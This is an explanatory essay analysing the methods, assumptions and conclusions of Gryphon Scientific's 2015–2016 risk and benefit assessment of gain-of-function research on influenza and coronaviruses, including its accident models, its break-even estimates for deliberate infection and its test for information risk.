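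It is harder to learn from an interview how closely people follow the rules. After the H5N1 contamination at CDC in 2014, for example, investigators needed freezer and sign-out records to find that the scientist had not had time for the full procedure. An interviewer without those records would have written down the procedure as the scientist described it. By promising not to conduct an audit, Gryphon probably got fuller answers, but it gave up the means of checking them against what people actually did. Because the answers were pooled, readers also cannot see whether one careless laboratory accounts for the worst end of a range.

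Other answers were predictions, such as how a hospital would respond to an outbreak of an unfamiliar respiratory disease. The hospital can describe its plan, but no record of the response exists yet.

Meyer and Casagrande acknowledged some of these limits. Safety staff told them that certain universities had decided against research on the most tightly regulated pathogens because of the paperwork, and young researchers feared that universities would prefer to hire people from less controversial fields. The paper notes that Gryphon had not interviewed university administrators to corroborate either claim. To support the claim that the dispute was driving young scientists away, it cites an informal poll by Julie Pfeiffer in which more than a quarter of respondents said they were less likely to work on these viruses and 5% said more likely. Many of the people making such claims stood to gain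 from lighter regulation. A panel slide from NSABB's January 2016 meeting alleged a major conflict of interest in the benefit assessment.

Researchers' stake in the study could still affect it through the facts they supplied to the outside analysts, who then decided what to make of them. Hiring outsiders was better than having researchers assess themselves, because the analysts could compare answers and set their own assumptions, but it helped least where practitioners were the only source.

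The most serious problem was that nobody knew some of the necessary facts, so adding virologists to the team would not have solved it. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, a talk prepared for the National Academies, Casagrande (2016) said that most potential releases from a life sciences laboratory begin with a human error, but that his team had found very little data on how often such errors occur there. Animal bites were an exception. For other errors, the team used rates from other industries. Even after years in a laboratory, one researcher sees too few accidents to estimate how often they happen. Casagrande also warned that bench researchers may not know enough about how their own strains spread and kill in human populations to describe them properly.

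Casagrande concluded that the team lacked the data to estimate absolute risk rigorously, but that much of the uncertainty canceled out when it compared one virus with another. If the model understates accidents by a factor of five for both a modified virus and a wild-type strain, the ratio between their risks stays the same. The errors don't cancel if people behave differently with the two viruses, such as by taking more care with the one they fear. He called for direct research on human error in life sciences laboratories, with at least as much investment as the nuclear, chemical and transportation industries put into studying human error in their own work.

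## How the assessment estimated laboratory infections and pandemics

Gryphon calculated accident risk with the same multiplication that Lipsitch, Klotz and Fouchier had used in their earlier estimates. Summarizing the draft for NSABB in January 2016, Casagrande defined risk as the product of the probability that an infection occurs outside containment, the probability that the outbreak then escapes local control, and the consequences of a global outbreak. The earlier estimates mostly used a single figure or range for each term, taken from accident records and the medical literature, while Gryphon built a separate model for each term.

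Estimating the stages separately shows where a change in a virus matters. In a talk the next month, Casagrande described a change that would make a virus two to three times as likely to escape local control and cause ten times as many deaths worldwide. Multiplying these effects gives a 20- to 30-fold increase in risk.

### Fault trees

The team chose which accidents to model by searching incident reports and earlier risk assessments for the most common and the most dangerous. The list that Casagrande showed NSABB in September 2015 included animal bites, needlesticks, spills, centrifuge leaks, samples that leave containment while still infectious, broken packages, floods and earthquakes.

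Gryphon then drew a fault tree for each type, a diagram that breaks an accident into the failures that must combine to cause it, each with its own probability. Nuclear engineers have long used fault trees, and the 1975 reactor study that Baruch Fischhoff recalled at the December 2014 symposium relied on them. Many of Gryphon's diagrams run forward from a mishap to its possible outcomes. Engineers would call these event trees, and the team used both names.

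The example below uses invented numbers. In it, a tube leaks in a BSL-3 laboratory's centrifuge, a machine that separates a liquid's contents by spinning it.

| Step | Invented value | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Workers run the centrifuge | 500 times a year | 500 runs |
| A tube leaks | 1 in 100 | 5 leaks |
| The sealed cup around the tube fails or is missing | 1 in 50 | 0.1 releases |
| The worker's respirator fails or is missing | 1 in 20 | 0.005 exposures |
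| The inhaled dose causes an infection | 1 in 10 | 0.0005 infections |

At these rates, the laboratory would have one such infection about every 2,000 years. The interval is long because the calculation multiplies the failure probabilities of several safeguards, none of which is very good alone. That multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent. A tired worker who forgets the sealed cup may also be careless with the respirator. If the respirator fails in one in four of those cases instead of one in 20, the interval drops to about 400 years.

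Gryphon had to estimate how often both gloves fail, since laboratory workers usually wear two pairs. The studies it used gave an overall failure rate of 7.67% for a single pair. If the two pairs fail independently, both fail in about 0.6% of cases. If whatever tears the outer glove always tears the inner one too, the second pair adds no protection. Gryphon found no data on which assumption is more accurate, so it used a range from full independence to none, with full independence as the most likely case. Elsewhere it multiplied probabilities as if the events were independent. At NSABB's January 2016 meeting, Steve Eubank of Virginia Tech warned that treating related events as independent could make the results too high or too low, according to NSABB (2016).

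The trees also track the amount of infectious material. They start with the amount the worker is handling and multiply it by a fraction at each safeguard, where one means the safeguard has no effect and zero means nothing gets past it. The amount left is the dose, and a dose-response curve converts it into a probability of infection. Separate models cover virus carried out on a worker's hands and virus drifting away from the building in the air.

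### Monte Carlo simulation

The exact values of most of these inputs are unknown, so Gryphon gave each one a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation repeatedly drew one random value from each range and calculated the result. The spread of the results shows how much the uncertainty in the inputs affects the estimate.

Gryphon Scientific's *Supplemental Information* (2024), written for the 2015–2016 assessment and put back online in 2024, explains how the team set the ranges. When the team knew only a minimum and a maximum, it treated every value between them as equally likely. When it also knew a typical value, it gave more weight to values near it.

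When the top of a range was more than ten times the bottom, Gryphon drew values on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten gets an equal share of the draws. For a quantity between 100 and 100 million, this lowers the median draw from about 50 million to 100,000. Gryphon argued that the logarithmic scale fits laboratory practice better because researchers spend much of their time working with diluted samples. That is reasonable for virus concentrations, but harder to defend for the rate of human error, where a wide range reflects ignorance more than real variety and the logarithmic scale still puts most of the draws toward the low end.

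### Literature, interviews and judgment

The inputs came from three kinds of source, and the supplement usually says which. These are some of them:

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge runs per laboratory per year | 125 to 1,250 | Interviews |
| Animals used per laboratory per year | 50 to 5,000 | Interviews |
| Chance that an air filter is faulty | 1.2% to 1.8% | Literature: 98 faults in 6,643 filter-years at an Australian laboratory |
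| Chance that a flu vaccine fails to protect a worker | 40% to 100%, most likely 56% | CDC data on seasonal vaccines, and the possibility that no vaccine exists |
| Chance that antiviral drugs fail to prevent a transmissible flu infection | 20% to 100% | Literature |
| Chance that a worker breaks a simple safety rule | 0.05% to 5% | Data from other industries |
| Chance that nobody notices an animal trying to escape | 0.1% to 10% | Judgment |

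Fouchier had used some of the same inputs in a calculation for his own laboratory. He assumed that vaccines gave 65% protection and antiviral drugs 80%. Gryphon's values ranged from zero to 60% for vaccines and from zero to 80% for antiviral drugs, so the calculation he presented as an estimate used values near the optimistic end of those ranges.

Workers at BSL-3 wear one of two main types of respirator. Gryphon Scientific judged that it had interviewed too few people to estimate how many workers use each type, so it used a single range broad enough to cover both.

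The team filled the remaining gaps with judgment, often making what it called conservative assumptions, which would overstate the risk if wrong. For example, it assumed that every splash inside a safety cabinet lands on the worker's glove, and that an escaped ferret always tries to bite the person who catches it. Sometimes it used distant analogies. To estimate how likely a ferret would be to want to escape, it cited news reports about mink let out of fur farms in Italy, Sweden, Ireland, Canada and Pennsylvania. That estimate has little effect on the results, because the team thought the chance of an animal getting out of the building was tiny.

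Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, complained that the draft's chapter on accidents did not reference its data and calculations, so readers could not tell how reliable they were. The supplement partly addresses this complaint with well over 150 footnotes, but readers must trace a figure in the main chapter back through dozens of inputs to find its source.

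### The weight of human error

The most influential inputs were also among the least certain. Most accidents begin with a person's mistake, and Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, gave two more reasons why human error dominates the risk: people fail more often than equipment does, and mistakes after an exposure can make its consequences much worse. Ritterson was Casagrande's colleague at Gryphon and had also worked on the assessment. (A later tally in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019) put human error behind 86 of 128 incidents reported to NIH.)

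Gryphon took its data on animal bites from a study of veterinary technicians in Minnesota, and the error rates it borrowed from other industries came mainly from aerospace and nuclear power. Earlier biosafety assessments had either not quantified human error or used one rate for every kind of mistake. Gryphon distinguished between slips of the hand, failures to follow a rule, and mistakes by people who lack the knowledge or experience to do the task properly. It used error rates of 0.05% to 5% for failures to follow a rule and 0.5% to 10% for mistakes from lack of knowledge.

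Gryphon Scientific applied that first range to workers who forget a respirator, ignore an airflow alarm, skip washing their hands, fail to report an exposure, or break isolation afterward. The first three behaviors are mostly lapses, and an error rate from a control room or a cockpit may suit them fairly well. But workers may decide not to report an exposure because they are embarrassed or afraid of losing their job, and a rate for inadvertent errors is of little help in estimating how often that happens.

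Gryphon also made an optimistic assumption about groups of workers who share an exposure. It assumed that each worker decides independently whether to report it, and that one report is enough to isolate them all. If each worker has a 5% chance of staying silent, the chance that all of them do is 0.25% for two workers and about 0.00003% for five. Colleagues who work under the same supervisor and have the same reasons to keep quiet would not decide so independently.

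Ritterson and Casagrande used an exhaust fan as an example to compare human error with equipment failure. They reported that the median chance of a fan failing was about 30 times lower than the chance of someone responding wrongly to the alarm. However, the supplement gives two different lower limits for the chance of fan failure, 0.015% in the text and about 0.000002% in the table of inputs. On a logarithmic scale, the first makes a fan failure about as likely as a wrong response to the alarm, and only the second makes it far less likely. The comparison is therefore weaker than it appears, but human error would still dominate because most of the accidents start with it.

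The last tree covers what happens after an exposure. Gryphon separated obvious accidents, which workers must report at once, from hidden or minor ones that may come to light only when somebody falls ill. The team estimated an 11% to 50% chance that a person infected with influenza would already be contagious by then. The upper figure came from an experiment in which researchers deliberately infected volunteers. A day later, about 70% were shedding virus, but only about 35% had the most common symptom. The lower figure came from studies of people who never develop symptoms. Gryphon acknowledged that the experiment was not designed to answer this question and asked for a study tracking shedding and symptoms in each person. The range for SARS was 0% to 13%, and the team used the same range for MERS because it found no data for that virus.

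### Local spread as a branching process

The second model is a branching process that simulates how the virus spreads once someone outside the laboratory has it. Each case infects a random number of other people, who each infect a random number in turn, and the chain either dies out or keeps growing. James Lloyd-Smith, the team's adviser on epidemic modeling, had developed the version that Gryphon used.

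For each virus, the model uses R0 and k, which describes how unevenly cases infect others. When k is high, most people infect one or two others. When k is low, most infect nobody and a few infect many, as happened with SARS and MERS.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why k matters. Suppose that each case has an even chance of infecting nobody or three people, so that R0 is 1.5. Call the chance that a chain dies out q. It dies out if the first case infects nobody, or if that case infects three people and all three of their chains die out, so:

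q = 1/2 + 1/2 × q³

The outbreak has about a 62% chance of ending by itself, even though the average case infects 1.5 people (R0 = 1.5). If instead nine cases in ten infect nobody and the tenth infects 15 people, R0 is still 1.5, but that chance rises to about 94%.

Gryphon's model improves on multiplying by a single probability of spread because it accounts for why most introductions of even a contagious virus die out. Gryphon took the properties of each virus largely from studies of past outbreaks, and drew on interviews with public health practitioners to estimate how hospitals and health departments would respond. The model followed laboratory workers separately from everyone else because employers monitor and isolate workers after an accident, and nobody does this for the public.

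The team ran the model with different assumptions about how strongly and for how long people would keep their distance from one another. These assumptions were matters of judgment. According to NSABB, Casagrande told the board in January that such measures would be hard to sustain for months or years.

Gryphon had planned to model how a virus moves between wild birds, poultry and people, but dropped the plan for lack of data. If a virus could spread among people, Gryphon modeled only the human outbreak. If it could spread only among birds, Casagrande explained, the team assumed that an infected bird would start a lasting outbreak with between zero and 1,000 human cases, with every number equally likely. The team based this range on the history of avian influenza. This method is much cruder than the rest of the model, and it assumes that no future bird outbreak will be worse than past ones.

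### Global deaths

To estimate deaths from outbreaks that escape local control, the team used the Interactive Influenza Model, which belongs to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the HHS agency that develops medical countermeasures for emergencies. BARDA and CDC had used the model to explore how different responses would limit a flu outbreak.

This is a compartment model. It does not follow individuals but divides the population into four groups and calculates how many people move from one to the next each day. In the simplest version:

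- Susceptible people (S) become infected at a rate of β × S × I / N per day. N is the population, I is the number of infectious people, and β is the number of people that each of them would infect in a day if everybody were susceptible.
- Exposed people (E) have the virus but cannot pass it on yet. They become infectious at a rate of σ × E, where 1/σ is the average length of that phase.
- Infectious people (I) recover or die at a rate of γ × I, where 1/γ is the average time for which they are infectious.
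- Removed people (R) have recovered or died and play no further part.

R0 is β divided by γ. BARDA's model adds detail by treating children and the elderly separately. Its designers built it for the United States, so Gryphon used published figures for each region's population, ages, household and classroom sizes, and vaccination rates to run it for several regions of the world.

In the simple version of the model, without control measures, the share of people who eventually catch the virus depends only on R0. It is about 58% when R0 is 1.5 and about 94% when R0 is 3. Doubling R0 from 1.5 to 3 therefore raises deaths by about 60%, because the virus runs out of people to infect, while doubling the case fatality rate doubles deaths. Gryphon's results for pandemic strains were similar. Making an already very contagious strain more contagious added few deaths unless people kept up their distancing,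 and Casagrande noted that deaths rise in direct proportion to the case fatality rate.

The third stage could be checked against historical data. In September 2015 the team reported that the model's best guess for seasonal flu was 40,000 deaths, which the team considered consistent with those data. The first stage could not be checked this way because there was no reliable count of laboratory-acquired infections to compare with the fault trees. Confidence in the model should therefore increase from the first stage to the last, but the final product is only as reliable as its least reliable term.

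### Why the results are ratios

According to Ritterson and Casagrande, NIH wanted the firm to measure the absolute risk of an accident as well as compare risks between viruses. The team lacked the data to measure absolute risk, so it relied on comparisons, in which it expected errors to cancel out. Klotz quotes the draft's justification that people make the same mistakes whatever virus they are handling. For example, a worker would overfill a centrifuge tube just as often with one pathogen as with another.

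An unknown cancels out of the ratio of two infection rates only if it changes both rates by the same factor. In the invented centrifuge example, suppose that a BSL-2 laboratory does the same work as the BSL-3 laboratory but without respirators. The BSL-3 laboratory has 0.0005 infections a year and the BSL-2 laboratory has 0.01, a ratio of 0.05. If tubes leak ten times as often as assumed, both rates rise tenfold and the ratio stays the same. But if respirators fail in one case out of five, not one in 20, only the BSL-3 rate rises, and the ratio increases to 0.2.

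The method works best for comparing a modified virus with its wild-type parent in the same laboratory. The staff, equipment and routines are the same for both, and in the fault trees, almost none of the properties that GOF experiments change affected how often workers would become infected. The differences in risk arise in the later stages, where the data are better.

The draft's Table 6.2 makes a harder comparison, between different viruses at different biosafety levels. It gives the chance of a laboratory-acquired infection relative to work with seasonal influenza:

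| Virus | Biosafety level | Relative chance of infection | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal influenza | BSL-2 | 1 (by definition) | – |
| Pandemic influenza | BSL-3 | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Avian influenza | BSL-3 | 0.43 (mostly infections of birds) | 0.21 to 0.90 |
| SARS | BSL-3 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| MERS | BSL-3 | 0.01 | 0.006 to 0.02 |

The figure for avian influenza includes infections of wild birds outside the laboratory, so it does not mean that workers catch avian flu four times as often as pandemic flu. The tenfold difference between seasonal and pandemic influenza comes largely from laboratory conditions rather than the virus. Casagrande credited the extra respiratory protection with most of the benefit of moving seasonal flu work to BSL-3. The 0.10 figure therefore depends on how reliably people wear respirators. The error rate for this is one of those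 the assessment borrowed, and it does not cancel out of the comparison.

Some of the conservative assumptions also skew comparisons between viruses. Gryphon judged that laboratory animals infected with SARS or MERS posed a negligible danger to people, and set that part of the coronaviruses' risk to zero. Overstating the danger from animals therefore raises only the influenza figures and makes the coronaviruses look safer by comparison.

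The percentiles reflect only the uncertainty that Gryphon put into the simulation. The range for pandemic influenza spans only a factor of about two, even though the rate for breaking a safety rule spans a factor of 100. The cancellation must be part of the reason. The true ratio could fall outside the range if error rates from nuclear plants and aircraft are wrong for virologists, or if the team missed an important kind of accident. NSABB's working group called the relative approach useful but challenging to interpret, according to the minutes of the January meeting.

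### The one absolute estimate

The ratio of two risks doesn't show whether either is acceptable, so Gryphon included one estimate of absolute risk, with heavy caveats. Klotz quotes it from the December draft, and the April 2016 version kept a four-page section on absolute risk.

The team considered 100 laboratories, most of them studying seasonal influenza at BSL-2, over 20 years. It knew of no laboratory-acquired infection in any of them. Either there had been none, it reasoned, or some had occurred and it did not have the reports. It then assumed that three infections had gone unrecorded. The rest is multiplication:

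1. Three infections in 20 years is 0.15 a year across all 100 laboratories.
2. About 2% of infections start a local outbreak, which makes 0.003 a year.
3. About 20% of local outbreaks become a pandemic, which makes 0.0006 a year.

The return period is the average time between events, or one divided by the yearly probability when that probability is small. Here it is about 1,700 years, within Gryphon's reported range of 750 to 5,000 years.

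That result assumes three infections, a number nobody observed. The return period would be about 5,000 years with one infection and 500 years with ten. Gryphon's reported range keeps the number of infections fixed at three, so its width appears to come from the two later steps. Klotz doubted that so many laboratories had gone so long without an infection, while Fouchier called the absolute estimate hypothetical because it was not based on recorded infections.

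Gryphon assumed a rate of three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years, equivalent to 100 laboratories operating for 20 years. There is a stronger argument for this rate than Gryphon's assumption. For a record of zero infections over that period, the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby had cited against Fouchier gives the same rate as the 95% upper limit. The estimate would be cautious if the record were complete, but that is unlikely, because a laboratory worker who catches seasonal flu in winter will probably assume the infection came from outside the laboratory.

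Gryphon's estimate works out to one pandemic per laboratory in about 170,000 years, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated one in 1,000 to 10,000 years. Nearly all of the difference comes from the chance that one infection becomes a pandemic, since Gryphon's assumed infection rate of 0.15% per laboratory-year is close to their 0.2%. Gryphon put that chance at 0.4% (2% multiplied by 20%), while Lipsitch and Inglesby had used 5% to 60%. Fouchier's highest figure was 0.003%. Gryphon's figure was therefore between theirs and Fouchier's, though it was for seasonal flu and the others were for modified bird flu.

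Klotz argued that the 2% step was unnecessary, because a single infected researcher can seed a pandemic directly, and that removing it would make the risk 50 times higher. But the step represents the chance that an infected worker passes the virus to the community at all, given that laboratories monitor and isolate staff after an exposure. Casagrande similarly told the board that a secretly infected member of the public is much more likely than a laboratory worker to start an outbreak. The 2% figure, however, depends on workers noticing accidents, reporting them and staying at home, and the team had no laboratory data on those behaviors.

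Klotz also disliked presenting risk as return periods, because they can make something sound safe when its consequences would be enormous. It is also easy to misread a return period of 1,700 years as meaning that the first pandemic is 1,700 years away, when the chance of at least one in the next 50 years would be about 3%. How bad a pandemic would be is also uncertain, since the team could not say whether a seasonal flu epidemic from a laboratory would add to the usual yearly toll or replace part of it.

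### The main finding

The draft's main conclusion on accidents was that a modified influenza strain that spread as well as a pandemic strain and had a case fatality rate of 5% or more would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any natural strain known at the time. Casagrande added that all other combinations of these properties would carry less total risk than the natural virus behind the 1918 pandemic. That virus was the draft's main comparator, a choice that critics soon disputed.

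The threshold follows almost directly from the structure of the model. Casagrande put the 1918 strain's case fatality rate at up to 5%. Deaths rise in proportion to that rate, so a strain that spreads equally well is riskier than the 1918 strain if it kills a larger share of those it infects. This conclusion depends little on the fault trees or the three assumed infections, so it is more robust than the absolute estimate. Policymakers could also use it to separate a small group of experiments from the rest, which neither camp's numbers had allowed.

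This statement, however, describes only what would follow if a strain had both properties, and does not estimate how likely an experiment is to produce one. Casagrande told the board that it is impossible to convert an increase in transmission between ferrets into a specific R0 for people in a city. He said it was unknown whether the strains that researchers had already made transmissible among ferrets were in the dangerous category or would have to spread even better to reach it.

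## How the assessment treated theft, sabotage and misuse of published results

Gryphon did not estimate how likely theft and sabotage were. These acts depend on what someone decides to do, whereas the mistakes that begin its accident models happen at some rate, even if nobody has measured it well. In a working group's draft paper from December 2015, NSABB (2015) explained that existing data offered no way to estimate the likelihood of deliberate acts. Gryphon instead calculated how often deliberate infections would have to happen to be as dangerous as accidents. For published results, it asked whether further research would give an attacker anything not already available.

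### Past incidents and existing security

The team began its analysis of acts against laboratories with incidents at US laboratories described in public sources. In September 2015 Casagrande told the board that his team was combining this record with what was publicly known about the motives and abilities of different groups. The team used this information to list possible combinations of actor, act and consequence, then reviewed security rules, and how laboratories apply them, to decide which combinations were plausible. Laboratories that hold select agents must vet their staff, control access and keep inventories, and those in the strictest tier must also assess whether people are suitable for the work.

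The working group concluded from this analysis that the most probable threats involve insiders, and that outsiders acting alone have little chance of causing harm if the required security is effective. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and former board member, asked in his slides for the January 2016 meeting, published by NSABB, whether anyone really thought security was always effective. The conclusion about outsiders assumed that security works, although the accident models gave almost every safeguard some probability of failing.

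The evidence had gaps too. According to NSABB's minutes, Kavita Berger, who helped lead this part of the study, told the board that the security data came mainly from public sources and concentrated on the United States. The team also spoke to intelligence and law enforcement professionals. But undetected thefts would not appear in any record, and agencies may not disclose thefts they prevented.

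Gryphon matched each plausible malicious act with an equivalent accident so that it could reuse its outbreak model. It assumed that either one or ten people were infected at the start, and compared modified viruses with wild-type strains. Much the same properties made a virus riskier whether the outbreak began with an accident or a malicious act, because the cause of the first infection hardly matters once an outbreak is under way. These results show how much harm an act could do if it succeeded. The working group pointed out that it is hard to judge a risk from its consequences alone.

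### The break-even frequency

The cause of the first infection matters much more before an outbreak begins. A covertly infected member of the public does not know about the exposure and keeps meeting people, so a local outbreak is much more likely than if the first person infected is a monitored laboratory worker.

An example with invented numbers shows what follows from this. Suppose that a group of laboratories has one accidental infection every ten years, and that an infected worker has a 2% chance of starting a local outbreak. Accidents then cause 0.002 outbreaks a year, or one every 500 years. Suppose also that a covertly infected member of the public has a 50% chance of starting one. The break-even frequency is the rate of covert infections at which both causes produce the same number of outbreaks:

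break-even frequency = 0.1 × 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.004 a year

This is one covert infection every 250 years. Covert infections could therefore be 25 times rarer than accidental ones and still pose the same risk. The later steps, from local outbreak to pandemic to deaths, are the same in both cases, so they don't affect the comparison.

Gryphon estimated that one covert infection would occur every 50 to 200 years. Casagrande used the same figure in the talk he prepared for the National Academies' second symposium.

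The break-even range of 50 to 200 years is roughly consistent with the assessment's one estimate of absolute risk, in which accidents at 100 laboratories caused 0.003 local outbreaks a year. If the team used the same accident rate for both calculations, the range implies that a covert infection has a 15% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak. According to Casagrande's slides, most influenza cases in the community infect at least one other person, which fits the upper end. Most SARS and MERS cases infect nobody else, so a covert infection with either virus would be less likely to start an outbreak.

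The break-even frequency depends directly on the estimated accident rate, unlike most of the assessment's results, which are ratios between two viruses in which errors in that rate cancel out. If accidental infections are ten times rarer than Gryphon assumed, the break-even becomes one covert infection every 500 to 2,000 years, and deliberate acts would make up a larger share of the total risk. Casagrande told the board that the absolute estimates were the weakest part of the study and should not be the basis for policy.

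### From the break-even to equal consideration

Gryphon advised giving biosecurity as much consideration as biosafety. It reasoned that covert infections would match the risk from accidents even if they happened only once or twice a century, or less often, and that thefts of infectious material had been frequent enough to make this a serious possibility.

This reasoning is a sensible way to handle an unknown probability because it only requires judging whether attacks could plausibly be more frequent than the threshold, not estimating how likely they are. Thomas Inglesby, of the UPMC Center for Health Security, disagreed with much of the assessment but thought this conclusion notable because accidents had dominated the previous three years of debate.

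The threshold is hard to compare with the historical record because it applies to infections of the public, while most of the record concerns thefts and other acts that need not infect anyone. If, hypothetically, one theft in 20 led to an infection, thefts would have to happen every 2.5 to 10 years to reach the threshold. They would also have to involve a virus capable of causing a pandemic, which many laboratories do not hold.

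Fifty years without a covert infection would not settle the question either. That record would rule out only rates above about one infection every 17 years, by the rule of three that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used against Fouchier, so the true rate could still be several times the break-even rate.

According to the minutes, Casagrande went further than his slides and said that security breaches pose at least as much risk as accidents. That claim requires an estimate of how often such breaches infect people, which the assessment did not have. Gigi Gronvall, Inglesby's colleague at the UPMC center, told the same meeting that accidents were the main source of risk and that policy should concentrate on them. She had no measured frequency of attacks either. The break-even calculation supports the more modest advice not to neglect biosecurity, but it can't show which risk is larger.

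The assessment does not show how much of the security risk comes from GOF research. The working group noted that parts of the analysis described threats that apply to any high-containment laboratory. A thief could take a wild-type strain as easily as a modified one, so the extra risk from GOF work depends on how much more dangerous the modified virus is than the wild type.

Inglesby objected to any use of history, because he did not think anyone could predict the misuse of biology by studying past events. He also wanted the assessment to consider what would happen internationally if funding this work became the norm. Casagrande defended his methods while acknowledging many limitations, and hoped the model was flexible enough to use in changing circumstances. That answers part of the objection, since the break-even calculation does not use the history of attacks. But Gryphon did use that history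 to choose which acts to model and to argue that the threshold could be met, and Inglesby's objection applies to both steps.

### The test for published results

Information risk needed a different method because a person who misuses a published finding never has to enter the laboratory that produced it. Gryphon asked three questions about each kind of GOF result:

- Could the information help someone cause more harm than they could with a wild-type virus?
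- Is it already public, and how simple are the published methods?
- Who would have both the ability and the motive to use it?

Gryphon first asked whether a result could help an attacker. If it could not, publishing it added no risk. If it could, Gryphon asked whether equivalent methods were already in print, and if they were, it treated the risk as "already realized" and counted none as remaining. Gryphon considered who might exploit the information only if it was useful and unpublished.

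By this test, little information risk remained for influenza, because researchers had already published the relevant methods. Gryphon noted, however, that some of these methods required specialist skill or achieved only part of what an attacker might want. It found significant risk for SARS and MERS, about which less had been published, although a lack of suitable laboratory models was holding back the research.

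The test can therefore give a field a lower score because more of its work has already been published. Under Gryphon's rule, once the ferret papers were published in 2012, any later paper with equivalent methods added no risk, even though the information was now available to everyone. The rule measures the additional risk from the next publication, not the total risk from everything in print.

The working group reached a different conclusion about coronaviruses in its draft paper, which described the information risk from future studies as small for influenza, SARS and MERS alike. Like Gryphon, the group argued that most of the information was already published. It also argued that information about pathogens more attractive to an attacker was readily available from research outside the GOF debate. This second reason may explain why the group was less worried than Gryphon about coronaviruses.

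Casagrande, however, warned in his talk for the second symposium that research on those other pathogens could easily create information risk too, and said that the study had examined only one component of the possible pandemic risks. If he was right, limiting the assessment to three groups of viruses left out some of the research where publication mattered most.

### What attackers might want

Relman thought the test required knowledge nobody has. An analyst who dismisses a result as useless to an attacker, or says an attacker would prefer something else, must assume what attackers want and how they choose. In his slides, he called this "grossly irresponsible guesswork" because it presumed that other people would act as the analysts would.

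Lipsitch similarly objected that attackers will not necessarily take an easier or more effective option just because one exists. People also choose what they know, or what has caught their attention.

At the January meeting, Relman described several ways someone might misuse published findings. Casagrande agreed that many were possible, but replied that a person intent on harm would gain little by making an already highly transmissible strain spread better.

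That reply is reasonable for an attacker who weighs effort against results, but Lipsitch and Relman would not take for granted that such attackers exist. It also leaves out viruses that do not yet spread well among people, which were the subject of the original dispute. Still, there is some reason to assume efficiency. Someone who chooses a needlessly difficult method is more likely to fail, so inefficient attackers add less to the risk than their numbers alone would suggest. Gryphon could have shown how much the conclusion depended on this assumption by repeating the test for attackers with poor judgment.

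### Does published information carry no further risk?

The argument that published information carries no further risk is strongest when a new study would only repeat what is already in print. Stopping such a study would lose any benefit it offered without keeping information from an attacker, who could still read the earlier papers.

However, few researchers set out to publish exactly what others have already published. Inglesby argued that new work would carry new information risks, for example if it led to more efficient techniques. Relman added that the literature did not yet contain optimized results, or every combination of findings that could matter. Kanta Subbarao, an NIH virologist who thought this research could proceed with caution and oversight, also listed as a limitation that the assessment did not consider new information when it addressed information risk.

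Gryphon's own qualification supports them. If some published methods require unusual skill, a paper that makes the work easier means more people could do it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that existing papers create a one-in-1,000 chance of misuse each year and that a new paper raises it to two in 1,000. The new paper adds as much risk as all the earlier ones together, even though the basic method was already public. Gryphon did consider how simple the published methods were, but in its headline conclusion for influenza it treated the remaining risk as minimal.

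A reviewer therefore has to judge how much a particular paper adds to what people can already do, which is harder than checking whether something similar has been published. A decade later, reviewers still had no agreed way to make that judgment. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), the Meselson Center at the research organization RAND said that institutions lacked clear guidance on assessing such risks without stifling research.

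Publication can also lead to harm without malicious intent. Relman pointed out that freely available findings allow others to recreate worrying strains in laboratories with weaker safety and security. Such a laboratory could have an accident even if its purpose was legitimate. Gryphon could model laboratories that lacked some safeguards, and Berger said that the assessment addressed some international issues. But the assessment did not fully cover the risk of a careless laboratory copying a published experiment. Its test for information risk concerned people who wanted to cause illness or death, and its accident models estimated what could go wrong in such a laboratory but not how many would exist because of a publication.

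Inglesby noted that the assessment judged risks over five years, although a risk lasts once created. A published method that only a few specialists can use today may become much easier to use as equipment and training improve, and by then nobody can withdraw the paper.

Relman wanted the government to rule out creating novel agents that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent, with possible exceptions. Drew Endy, a board member, saw the value of a strong norm but worried that calling research unacceptable might attract people who wanted to do harm. Relman answered that stating the norm would alert scientists who had not thought about the consequences of their work.

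## How the assessment judged the benefits of the research

Gryphon assessed the benefits of gain-of-function research separately from the risks and by a different method, without simulations or probabilities. It asked what this research could contribute to science and public health that safer research could not.

### From a claim to a benefit

Gryphon started with the published debate. According to Casagrande's slides for the January 2016 meeting, the team listed every argument for and against the research, contacted every author who had made one, and tried to confirm or refute each argument. In its interviews, Gryphon asked researchers and people who used their results whether GOF experiments gave more conclusive or faster answers than the alternatives, and how a finding changed what health officials did.

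The team then matched the research to specific needs. In September 2015, Casagrande and his colleagues gave the board the example of a vaccine against a new pandemic flu strain, which takes at least six months to become available. GOF research can shorten the wait by finding vaccine strains that grow faster, but so can adjuvants, which are ingredients that let each dose contain less virus. Governments can also stockpile vaccines before a pandemic starts. Each approach has obstacles. Regulators might have to license the modified strains, they had licensed only one pandemic vaccine with an adjuvant, and money for stockpiles was short. In May, Casagrande had described such obstacles as a proxy for how likely a benefit was to materialize.

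The team counted a benefit as unique if GOF research could meet a need "uniquely, more effectively, or more rapidly" than the alternatives. A benefit could therefore count as unique even if safer methods would eventually provide it.

The alternatives included computer models, experiments on parts of a virus, work with weakened strains, and loss-of-function research, in which scientists disable a feature of a virus to see what the virus can no longer do. Loss-of-function research shows that the feature is necessary for some ability, but not that it is sufficient. Scientists can test whether it is sufficient with a GOF experiment, by adding the feature to a strain that lacks the ability. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, describe the two kinds of experiment as complementary. This is a good reason to think that some GOF results have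 no exact substitute, though it doesn't show that public health needs them.

### What the draft concluded

Casagrande's January slides give these conclusions from the December 2015 draft:

| Use of the research | Conclusion about GOF approaches |
|---|---|
| Producing enough effective flu vaccine | Uniquely critical, and the only way to improve production in the near term |
| Improving how well seasonal flu vaccines work | Potentially helpful |
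| Judging which animal flu viruses might cause a pandemic | Informative, though other data contribute more |
| Developing new flu drugs and getting them approved | Uniquely critical |
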